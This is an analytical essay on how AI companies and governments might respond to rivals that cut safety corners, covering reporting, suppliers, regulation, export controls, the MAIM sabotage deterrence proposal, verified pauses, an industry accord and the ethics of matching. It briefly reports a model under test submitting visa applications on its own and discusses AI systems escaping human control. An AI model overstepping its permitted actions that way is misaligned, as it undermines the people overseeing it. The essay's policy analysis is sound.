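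When reporting is voluntary, a company that discloses an incident looks more careless than one that keeps quiet. Governments can reduce this disadvantage by asking every company to report. In October 2026 the White House set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, named after the US government's new official term for AI, "super intelligence". An incident at Anthropic prompted its first action, according to Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. A State Department spokesman said that a model under test had submitted visa applications. The task force then told AI companies to report incidents, as Stan (2026) describes in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

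Companies can also warn each other privately. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes an information-sharing agreement that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced in March 2025. Few details are public, and the six members Felstead lists do not include xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. A private warning can help a rival fix a flaw before criminals find it, but it puts no public pressure on a rival that doesn't care. OpenAI and Anthropic went further in a 2025 pilot, in which they evaluated each other's models. This gives a company evidence about its competitor if the competitor agrees to take part.

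### Refusing chips, cloud services or customers

A cloud provider can hurt a careless developer quickly, because cutting off its servers stops the developer's model from answering customers. A chip maker that stops selling to the developer has a slower effect, since the developer keeps the chips it already has. Either company may be reluctant to act because a large AI developer is a valuable customer. Some cloud providers also compete with the developers they serve or own stakes in them, so a refusal on safety grounds may look like an attempt to harm a competitor.

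A supplier can easily set a condition for ending a refusal, which is often harder to do with matching. For example, it could write into its contract that it will suspend service if the developer fails an outside audit and restore it when the developer passes. The developer then knows what to fix and what it will get in return.

### Liability and regulation

Courts can make a company pay for the harm it causes, and that prospect may make it more careful. Liability works poorly for the largest dangers, because a company can lose no more than it has. If a company worth $10 billion releases a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $100 million. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, though no insurer could cover a disaster that ruined it too.

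Regulation can stop a release before it does harm, but only if the rules bind the careless company. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime Of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes an American executive order of June 2026 that set up a voluntary review, in which developers submit advanced models to federal agencies 30 days before release. A rival can avoid this delay by not taking part.

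The government also kept the review rules private. In September a group of advocates asked President Trump to publish them (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that critics feared the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Secrecy also weakens the review as a response to an unsafe rival, because a competitor can't tell whether the rival passed a hard test or an easy one.

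### Export controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and has tightened and loosened the rules since. These controls limit what a foreign rival can do, but they do little to make it more careful because they don't depend on its safeguards. A Chinese company that improved its testing would not get more chips.

How long chip controls delay a rival depends on where the rival's progress comes from. In Gan's two-country model, a follower needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. By Gan's equations, halving the follower's computing power would lengthen this to just under 14 months, and cutting it off from the leader's ideas would lengthen it to about 20. Chips matter less because research speed in the model grows only with the square root of computing power, and because the follower at first borrows most of its progress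 from the leader. The split between borrowed and original progress comes from Gan's assumptions rather than from measurement, but it suggests that a leader worried about a careless follower should guard its own research at least as closely as its chips.

China proposed its own controls on October 16, 2026, covering 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the draft would restrict the deployment of certain models overseas but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. It would therefore do little about an unsafe Chinese model that foreigners use online, or one whose weights anyone can already download.

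### Defenses against the harm itself

If a rival's unfiltered model helps criminals break into hospital networks, the careful company could give hospitals and software makers early access to its own best model so that they can find the flaws first and repair them. The clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity included in the June executive order could help share these findings. To guard against biological threats, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and governments can stockpile protective equipment.

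Defenses do not penalize the rival, and may even spare it embarrassment by preventing harm. But they are the only response in the table that both works without the rival's cooperation and protects people from every other careless developer. They are least effective against a system that escapes control, because the defenders may not know what it will do.

### Threats to sabotage a dangerous project

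A state may conclude that none of this will stop a rival on the verge of decisive power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and could go as far as bombing data centers. Each state would hold back because it expects this response. The paper calls the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and argues that it already describes the great powers' position.

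MAIM resembles a reprisal because it threatens a normally unlawful act to change a rival's behavior. It has one important advantage over matching, since a successful attack removes a dangerous project instead of adding one. But it would fail the first legal requirement for a reprisal, which is that it respond to a violation, because building a powerful AI system does not in itself breach international law. Bombing a data center would also be a use of force, which rules it out as a countermeasure.

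Detection is a serious weakness. Spies can find a large data center, but the threat depends on what runs inside it, and a better training method may need no new buildings. Suppose a rival makes a real bid for dominance in one year out of ten. Intelligence services notice 90% of real bids, but in 5% of the other years they mistake ordinary research for one. Alarms would then come in 13.5% of years, and a third of them would be false. A state that acted on every alarm would attack an innocent project about once every 22 years.

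It is also unclear what should count as a bid for dominance. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and the same system might both serve customers and automate weapons research. If the threshold is low, states will threaten ordinary commercial work, but if it is high, they may attack too late. A vague threshold has some deterrent value because states don't know how close they can safely get, but it also makes them more likely to cross it by accident.

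The target may then strike back. It could see a cyberattack on its most valuable laboratory as the start of a war, especially if the same intrusion would let the attacker into military networks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend agreeing on the steps of escalation in advance and building data centers away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Those precautions would reduce the damage but wouldn't make the target more willing to accept an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are undecided about such a regime because of the risk of war. Like Gan, they also note that new technology could make the deterrence temporary. A state could bury its data centers, for instance, or spread its training over many sites.

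Fudenberg and Koh observe that the threat of sabotage could also sustain cooperation between the United States and China. Sabotage would then be the penalty for breaking an agreement both sides had accepted, which answers part of the objection about thresholds. The two governments would first have to agree on what to limit.

### The campaign to pace the frontier

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that would let developers "deliberately pace" automated AI research. The signatories wanted the means to carry out a slowdown rather than a slowdown itself, since no company or country could safely agree to one without a way to check on rivals. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists had signed by late September.

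Dario Amodei went further that September and called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon voiced support. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he proposed a law to slow development. It would require companies to assess their risks, accept outside testing, let evaluators work inside their laboratories, and wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one. The government could block training that it judged too risky.

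Under such a law, a company that slows down would know that its domestic rivals face the same penalty, instead of having to trust them to follow, as it does under the company rules in the last section. The law would not give the same assurance about foreign rivals, which is why the letter called for an international effort.

Critics suspect the companies' motives. Fudenberg and Koh cite warnings from the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz that government intervention could mainly protect the firms already at the top. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", the charge being that established companies would shape the rules to keep newcomers out.

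This objection applies more to some parts of the plan than others. If every developer had to pay $20 million a year for outside testing, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.04% of it, while one with revenue of $40 million would spend half. A compulsory wait before using a much stronger model, by contrast, would mostly affect the companies that have such models. Lawmakers could address much of the problem by applying the costly rules only to the most capable systems. A rule can also enrich the firms that asked for it and still prevent a disaster, so the companies' motives don't determine whether the rules would make AI safer.

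### The White House Accord

So far the administration has preferred a voluntary pledge to a law. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had circulated the draft. Executives from Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but neither company signed, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

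webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a wire report, quotes most of the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and that keep them from hacking other systems;
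- an internal team that makes sure those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text notes that lawmakers might later make the steps law. The accord creates no legal duties or penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) contrasts two reactions to it. Amodei stressed that it was only "a start", while Sacks declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

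At first the accord had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on deadlines with the task force in December. By December 31, each company is to have its internal team in place, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

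The accord is a modest improvement on each company checking itself, but it gives limited help to a company deciding how to respond to a careless rival. Each company hires its own auditor, and the accord doesn't require anyone to publish the results, as Gan notes. A signatory may therefore never learn that another has failed, and the accord includes no agreed response if it does. Nvidia, which supplies chips to much of the industry, could put more pressure on a careless signatory than any of the others could, but it has not promised to refuse chips to anyone.

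Gan's main criticism is that the accord sets no limit on speed, so each company still gains as much as before by going faster. Better audits might even encourage companies to speed up. When Gan assumes that better audits make safety research more productive, the racing labs go faster and lose 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk.

### Antitrust limits on slowing down together

Rivals who want to go beyond the accord and agree on a slower pace may run into American antitrust law, which forbids competitors to restrain trade by agreement. If two companies agree to hold back their next models for six months, their customers have to wait for a better product, and a court could see the agreement as a cartel limiting its output. Felstead lists output limits among the main legal dangers of cooperation on safety, along with fixing prices, dividing up markets and sharing commercially sensitive information.

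Good intentions may not make an agreement between competitors legal. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits and harms to competition, and safety is hard to include in that comparison. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings.

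Two companies would take less antitrust risk by agreeing on how to test a model for dangerous abilities than by agreeing on when to release it. Gan points to Justice Department guidance that applies the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures and standard-setting. The regular meetings under the White House Accord may still raise antitrust concerns, although its commitments cover safety controls, not speed. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, helps lead the task force. That may reassure the companies a little, but state governments and private parties can also bring antitrust cases.

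The law affects punishment as well as restraint. A single cloud provider may generally refuse to serve a careless developer, but if several agreed to do so together, the developer could accuse them of an illegal boycott.

Felstead argues that uncertainty alone can deter companies even from lawful cooperation. The two federal agencies had joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors until 2024, and that year Anthropic asked regulators to explain what kinds of safety coordination they would allow. Companies can avoid much of the problem if each announces its own conditions for holding back without making an agreement, as Anthropic has done, or if all of them obey a law that sets the pace.

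### Why a verified pause has a limited life

Governments can agree to slow down without worrying about antitrust law, but they have to be able to check on each other. Gan examines a plan by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matched the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country would declare its computing power. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centers, and developers could train models only at audited sites.

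Gan argues that such a pause gets harder to sustain the longer it lasts, because both countries stop advancing their AI models but keep acquiring chips. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year. A follower that began cheating on the first day would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. If it waited two years, it would have four times the research capacity and need only 5.7 months. The gap would be the same, but the leader would have less than half as long to notice and respond.

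Inspectors have to work harder to deter cheating when they have less time to catch it. If they have a 10% chance of catching a secret project each month, they have a 72% chance of catching it within 12 months but only a 47% chance within six. To have a 72% chance within six months, they would need a 19% chance each month, which means more inspectors, more sensors and more intrusion.

At some point the monitoring costs more than a country gains from the agreement. In Gan's example this happens when the time to respond falls below 6.9 months, in month 19 of the pause. The date depends heavily on the terms:

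| Terms of the pause | How long Gan's example supports it |
|---|---|
| **Basic case** | 18.9 months |
| **Both countries also do verified safety research** | 25.5 months |
| **Monitoring costs half as much** | 31.8 months |
| **Monitoring costs twice as much** | Not at all |

None of these periods comes close to the five years in the AI Futures Project's plan. The exact figures depend on national payoffs that Gan assumed, but the mechanism only requires that chips keep accumulating. An agreement that also limited new chips would therefore lengthen these periods, and in this model a complete freeze would remove the time limit.

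Monitors also have less time when rivals are well matched. Deterring a follower with as much computing power as the leader takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the basic case. Chip controls could therefore make a pause easier to verify, though the country they target would have to accept an agreement that kept it behind.

Gan accounts for the resources monitoring requires but not for the security risks it may create. An inspector who can confirm that a data center complies with the rules also learns where it is, how it is protected and perhaps what it runs. A government that expects a rival to sabotage its AI projects has good reason to withhold that information.

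## Whether a rival's conduct can justify imposing risk on others

A lawsuit puts pressure on a careless developer without making anyone else less safe. But if a rival responds by dropping its own misuse filter, criminals can use its model against hospitals, banks and ordinary people. Most of these people have never dealt with either company, and they could reasonably ask why one company's carelessness should entitle another to endanger them.

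### The danger of becoming prey

The best-known argument against following rules that nobody else follows comes from Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), which describes people living without a government. Hobbes argues that each of them should give up some freedom for peace, but only if others are willing to do the same. In the chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature*, he adds that anyone who kept every promise when nobody else did would "make himself a prey to others". The rules exist to keep people alive, so following them to one's own destruction defeats their purpose. People in that position must still want the rules to take effect, but they don't have to follow them yet.

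A careful developer with careless rivals can make the same argument, and so can a state. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Bessent added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI.

Hobbes permits people to break the rules only when following them would bring "certain ruin", and a company that has lost a fifth of its customers isn't ruined. The permission also ends once people have enough security that others will follow the rules, and anyone who breaks them after that is choosing war. A developer can't decide for itself that its rivals have abandoned the rules, since Hobbes held that "no man is a fit arbitrator in his own cause".

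Hobbes was also writing about people with no courts or police. AI companies are subject to both, and their governments can restrain a careless competitor. His argument applies better to states, which have no authority above them.

### Fairness and people outside the agreement

A company might complain instead that it is being exploited. The philosophers H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls argued that people who benefit from others' sacrifices in a joint scheme owe a similar sacrifice in return. If the others stop making theirs, the duty seems to lapse, because anyone who carries on is making sacrifices for people who make none. A careful developer's safeguards help keep the public willing to use AI, and a careless rival benefits from that willingness without making a similar sacrifice.

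In *The End of Reciprocity*, the legal scholar Mark Osiel examines this argument in the context of war, asking whether Al Qaeda's contempt for the law of war released the United States from its duties toward captured Al Qaeda members. People who had to choose the laws of war without knowing which side they would be on might well reject a law that bound them more tightly than their enemy. In contract law, a serious breach by one party generally frees the other from its obligations. One-sided rules may also reward the offender, since a group can go to war at less risk if it knows that its enemy will not bomb houses with families inside.

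Osiel argues against treating fairness as the deciding principle. One problem is that fairness between rivals leaves out third parties. Suppose two factories on a river agree to clean their waste water, and then one stops. The other has a grievance and may owe its rival nothing more under the agreement. But the villagers downstream never signed it, and they need clean water as much as before. The second factory's duty not to poison them didn't come from the agreement, so the first factory's breach can't end that duty. Courts have rejected the "you too" defense for a similar reason.

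Osiel's own case for restraint depends on honor and on what he calls diffuse reciprocity. George Washington claimed a right of reprisal after the British treated American captives so badly that more died in captivity than in battle. He still ordered his officers to treat 221 British prisoners from Princeton humanely. Under diffuse reciprocity, a country that shows such restraint may get nothing back from its enemy, but it benefits from a legal system that many other countries support. A developer that keeps its filter might likewise earn the trust of regulators and future employees if they can tell that it is being careful, which is often difficult.

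Osiel also reports that armies have almost never shown restraint toward an enemy that showed none, so a good moral case for restraint doesn't make it likely. *The End of Reciprocity* (2009) concludes that the law's treatment of reciprocity is incoherent, but that lawyers are right to reject both the view that every duty depends on the enemy's conduct and the view that none does.

### Keeping up as the lesser evil

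Some defenders of matching accept that it endangers innocent people but argue that holding back would endanger more. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, give two reasons why safety research might require access to the most advanced systems. Researchers learn more by studying the powerful systems that worry them than by studying weaker ones, and those powerful systems can do some of the research. A developer that falls behind may lose both benefits, along with its influence on how governments regulate AI. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it withdrew its promise to pause.

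Defenders often add that if a careful company doesn't serve the customers who want an unfiltered model, someone worse will. Those customers might go to a developer that also neglects testing and leaves its weights unguarded. Refusing would then cost the careful company money, and people would face the risks of poor testing and unguarded weights as well as those of an unfiltered model. If all this is true, the argument is strong, because the people the refusal was meant to protect would be better off if the company had served those customers itself.

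*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) considers a related defense of mistreating Emma, an imagined digital emulation of a human mind. Her makers say that if they treat her well, a rival will win the race. The paper replies that people rightly set a very high bar for harming some individuals to benefit others, and that many of history's atrocities were defended this way. It also calls the competitive argument "perversely self-fulfilling", because companies that act on their fear of competition increase that competition.

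The comparison is imperfect because mistreating Emma certainly harms one known victim, while a missing filter spreads a small risk over many people. The point about self-fulfilling fears applies to both cases. Bessent's remark gives Chinese officials a reason to say the same about the United States.

### People who have done nothing wrong

Harming a wrongdoer is easier to justify than harming a bystander. Farrell, in *Justification of Deterrent Violence*, starts from cases in which someone's wrongful conduct forces another person to choose between harming the wrongdoer and being harmed. It seems fair for the wrongdoer to bear the harm, and Farrell uses this principle to justify both self-defense and some deterrent violence. A developer that releases a dangerous model may deserve to lose customers or pay a fine. But if a competitor responds by releasing a second unfiltered model, and criminals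 use it to attack a hospital, the patients there have not forced such a choice on anyone.

The philosopher Michael Walzer tests the same intuition against a reprisal that may have worked. In August 1944, French resistance fighters at Annecy learned that German forces had executed 80 French prisoners and were about to kill more. They decided to shoot 80 of their German prisoners in return. The Red Cross won a delay and asked the Germans to treat captured fighters as prisoners of war. After six days without a reply, the French shot the 80 men. The Germans apparently executed no more resistance fighters, though their army was hard-pressed by then and they may have stopped for other reasons.

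Walzer sympathizes with the French and thinks they were less guilty than the Germans, who broke the rules first. He still calls the shootings murder, because the prisoners were ordinary soldiers who had not ordered or carried out the executions. The French could have published the names of the Germans responsible and promised to try them, or raided the prisons holding their comrades. Walzer writes that if a raid failed, they could only try again.

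Walzer thinks, however, that Churchill was entitled to threaten Germany with poison gas in reply to gas, because soldiers are already legitimate targets and only a legal convention protects them from that weapon. His judgment depends on who would suffer from the response. By analogy, a company may respond to a careless rival by taking its customers or suing it, but not by exposing the public to a danger they have a right to be protected from.

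A company that drops its filter doesn't intend to kill anyone, so its conduct is more like dangerous driving than like the shootings at Annecy. People accept some risk from strangers. Every driver endangers pedestrians a little, and most pedestrians benefit from having cars and ambulances. But a drunk driver can't excuse himself by pointing out that other drivers are drunk.

Outsiders can't rely on the developers' own fear of disaster to protect them either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models a race in which a catastrophe harms every firm equally, whoever causes it. This harm cancels out when a firm compares deploying now with waiting, so making the catastrophe worse doesn't slow the race. The result depends on the assumption that a firm can't lower the danger by waiting.

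### "Someone else will do it anyway"

The claim that someone worse will step in would excuse far too much if it were enough on its own. An informer could use it to justify working for a secret police force that would easily find another informer. If two companies released models that each gave terrorists the same help with attacking a power grid, each could correctly say that the attack would have happened without its model, and by this reasoning neither would be to blame.

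The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) treated this excuse as one of several arguments that an individual's act makes no difference. He admitted that the excuse is very hard to fault if we judge acts only by their consequences, though few people take it seriously in ugly cases.

A related excuse is that one's own contribution is too small to matter. In Glover's example, a hundred armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch. The following week, each bandit takes a single bean from every villager's bowl. Nobody would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed no one, but the villagers go just as hungry. Developers make the same mistake if each dismisses its own increase in risk because it is small compared with a total that the others keep raising.

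Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of course notes on Glover's paper, points out that an act that seems to make no difference may also start a spiral. One company's decision to drop its filter can make it easier for the next company to do the same. Glover contrasts someone who stops helping to push a car, which makes the others push harder, with someone who doesn't vote, which burdens nobody. The notes argue that failing to do one's part can be unfair even when it doesn't burden the others.

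What others will do still matters, despite these replies. If the company's refusal let a far more dangerous developer take over the market, the people harmed would take little comfort in knowing that the company hadn't harmed them itself. The company has to estimate, among other things, how likely that is.

### A break-even calculation

In this example with invented numbers, a rival's unfiltered model adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a disaster. If the careful company matches it, the added risk rises to 3 points. The company claims that staying near the front will give it enough influence to remove a share, *s*, of those 3 points, perhaps by persuading the government to require filters for everyone. If it holds back, it has no such influence and the added risk stays at 2 points.

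If the influence is certain to occur, it must remove a third of the total risk for matching to break even, because 3(1 − *s*) = 2 when *s* is one third. If it occurs only with probability *p*, then *p* × *s* must equal one third.

| Chance that the influence materializes | Share of the total risk it must remove |
|---|---|
| **100%** | 33% |
| **80%** | 42% |
| **60%** | 56% |
| **50%** | 67% |
| **40%** | 83% |
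| **Below 33%** | No share is enough |

A company that sees an 80% chance of halving the risk would expect matching its rival to reduce it from 2% to 1.8%. If the true chance is only 50%, matching raises the risk to 2.25%. For a disaster that would kill a million people, the extra quarter of a percentage point means 2,500 more deaths on average.

Timing can also change the result. If half of the 3 points comes before the company has any influence, it can reduce only the remaining 1.5. Even if the company were certain to gain influence, it would then have to remove two thirds of that remainder to break even. Restraint may also bring some influence. If keeping the filter persuaded the government to cut the rival's 2 points by a tenth, the break-even value of *p* × *s* would rise from 33% to 40%.

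The likelihood that someone else will step in has the opposite effect. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a newcomer will add 1 point of risk unless the careful company takes the customers first. Holding back then leads to 2.6 points of risk on average, and *p* × *s* needs to be only about 13%. Companies that favor matching therefore have a reason to believe in a worse replacement, so they should have to name it.

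Even if matching a rival lowers the total risk, the people put at risk may still have grounds to object. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient in an emergency because the operation, though dangerous, improves that patient's odds. If matching lowered everyone's risk from 2 points to 1.8, each person would have a similar reason to accept it, and their lack of consent would matter less. But if dropping the filter led to attacks on hospitals this year, while the company's influence prevented a different disaster in ten years, the patients in those hospitals would be harmed for the sake of other people's safety.

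### Forecasting one's own good influence

The company itself supplies the most important estimate in this calculation, and it has a lot of money at stake. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is unusually open about this problem in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (2025), where he explains his decision to join the company. Anthropic employees often hold shares in it, so choosing safety over commercial success can cost them money, and they could lose a great deal if the company dropped out of the race. Carlsmith planned to accept his shares for the time being and reconsider later.

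Another Anthropic employee replied in the comments that the value of the shares hardly affected their decisions. A reader pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences them. Others suggested that working among friends who all believe in a company may distort a person's judgment more than shares do. An insider's sincere confidence is therefore weak evidence for Anthropic's forecasts, though none of this shows that the forecasts are wrong.

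Insiders who take the danger of AI equally seriously also disagree about their own company's conduct. Axios reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, left in September 2026 because he thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon's warning and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, but he believed Anthropic was trying its best.

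A company could make its claim easier to test by writing down what it expects its influence to achieve and by when. It might predict that a law requiring outside audits will pass within 18 months. If the law has not passed by then, the company would have to lower its estimate of that influence, and it would find it harder to use the same promise to excuse weakening another safeguard.

### Threatening a release that would be wrong

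A company might want its rival to fear that it would match a less safe deployment, even if it thinks matching would be wrong. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978) imagines a similar case, in which a country can prevent a nuclear attack only if it really intends to retaliate. The country knows that retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and that it would have conclusive moral reasons not to go through with it. Kavka argues that the country would be right to form the intention, because doing so would very probably prevent the attack, but wrong to act on it.

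This conflicts with the common belief that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. McMahan writes in *Deterrence and Deontology* that this belief underlies the most familiar moral objection to nuclear deterrence. McMahan rejects the objection but thinks there are other strong arguments against the policy. The problem also arises in criminal law. In *Contrived Defenses*, Finkelstein and Katz observe that property owners are perhaps allowed to threaten thieves with deadly force that they are not allowed to use, and ask whether it becomes permissible to carry out a sincere threat that has failed to deter.

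The philosopher David Gauthier thought it could. *Devil's Bargains*, an essay by David Lewis, sides with Kavka against Gauthier, but warns that not every case of deterrence raises the paradox. Kavka himself limits it to cases with four features:

- The defender probably has to intend harm to innocent people in order to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust act.
- The intention would very likely succeed.
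- Both harms are very large, and the threatened one is no more than roughly equal to the other.
- The defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the threat.

A company's threat to drop a filter in response to a rival's conduct would usually be unnecessary and ineffective. The company could try a lawsuit, publicity or a complaint to regulators instead, and a danger that everyone shares puts little pressure on the rival.

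With the invented numbers from the break-even example, a release by the rival leads to 2 points of risk, or 3 if the company matches it. Suppose the rival has a 50% chance of releasing its model if nobody threatens it, so the average risk is 1 point. If the company will really match, its threat lowers the average risk only if it cuts the chance of a release below one third. A threat that cuts the chance only to 40% raises the average risk to 1.2 points. A bluff would be safer, because any drop in the chance of a release would reduce the risk.

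Bluffing is hard for a company that people trust to be careful. Kavka points out that groups that decide collectively are bad at bluffing, and that leaks or spying may expose the bluff. A developer that publishes its safety rules and employs hundreds of safety researchers has an extreme version of this problem. Iranian officials had a similar difficulty when they threatened to use gas despite Khomeini's reported refusal to allow it.

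The company couldn't easily fake the punishment either. Walzer wonders why the French at Annecy didn't hide their prisoners and announce that they were dead. But if the company falsely announced that it had removed a filter, customers would discover within minutes that the filter still worked.

Kavka discusses two ways to make such a threat believable, and both would be bad for a developer. The developer could hand the decision to someone eager to retaliate, or to a machine that does so automatically. An automatic rule would drop the filter even if the report that triggered it was false. The developer could instead change its own character until it was willing to carry out the threat. Kavka thinks it could sometimes be right for a good person to try to become worse in this way. In a company, that would mean promoting managers who care less about outsiders, and they would still make every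 other safety decision after the threat had succeeded.

### What states owe their citizens

Unlike a company, a government has a duty to protect its citizens, and it can claim some authority to accept risks on their behalf. Voters can remove it if they disagree. A company's shareholders can authorize it to risk their money but not other people's lives. Carlsmith opposes letting any private company endanger all of humanity, although he has joined one that he thinks may do so.

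A state's authority to impose risk also has limits. Only about 4% of the world's population lives in the United States, so a global disaster caused by an American system would mostly kill people who had no vote on it. A government's duty to protect its citizens may allow it to give their safety extra weight, but it must still give some weight to everyone else's.

Matching a rival's conduct may not protect the citizens either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers for a country that races. Its rival may win anyway. The race may start a war, because AI is harder to count than missiles and each side may misjudge the other's strength or fear a sudden shift in power. And whichever country is ahead may lose control of its own systems, which would harm its citizens along with everyone else.

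Rendall and colleagues also judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, which undermines Bessent's premise. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but they consider such certainty implausible and note that a country's own choices affect what its opponent does. The best reply for a government that wants to race is that it may not get a second chance if it wrongly trusts a rival. If the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the others permanently, that mistake might be as disastrous for the government's citizens as an accident.

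Even then, a state can move quickly without dropping every safeguard. Weak protection for model weights, for example, would make it easier for the rival to steal the system meant to keep the state ahead.

### Which precautions a rival can make pointless

Some safeguards obstruct many legitimate users and protect almost nobody. For example, a filter may block hundreds of harmless questions from security engineers for every dangerous request it stops. A company can justify loosening such a filter on these grounds alone, which would be more honest than citing a rival's conduct.

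A rival's conduct can also change what a safeguard achieves. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 criminals a month ask the careful company's model for help, and its filter stops them all. After the rival releases its model, 95 of them would use that one instead. The filter now protects the public from only five criminals a month, so the case for keeping it is weaker. The public has the same claim to protection as before, but the filter now does little to meet it. The filter would become valuable again if the rival withdrew or repaired its model.

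Other precautions are just as useful after a competitor abandons them. One is a company's monitoring of its own system for signs that it is trying to escape human control, since each company's system can escape separately. Another is guarding the weights of a model that is more dangerous than anything criminals can already get. Dropping either precaution would expose outsiders to a new risk that the rival's carelessness does not reduce.
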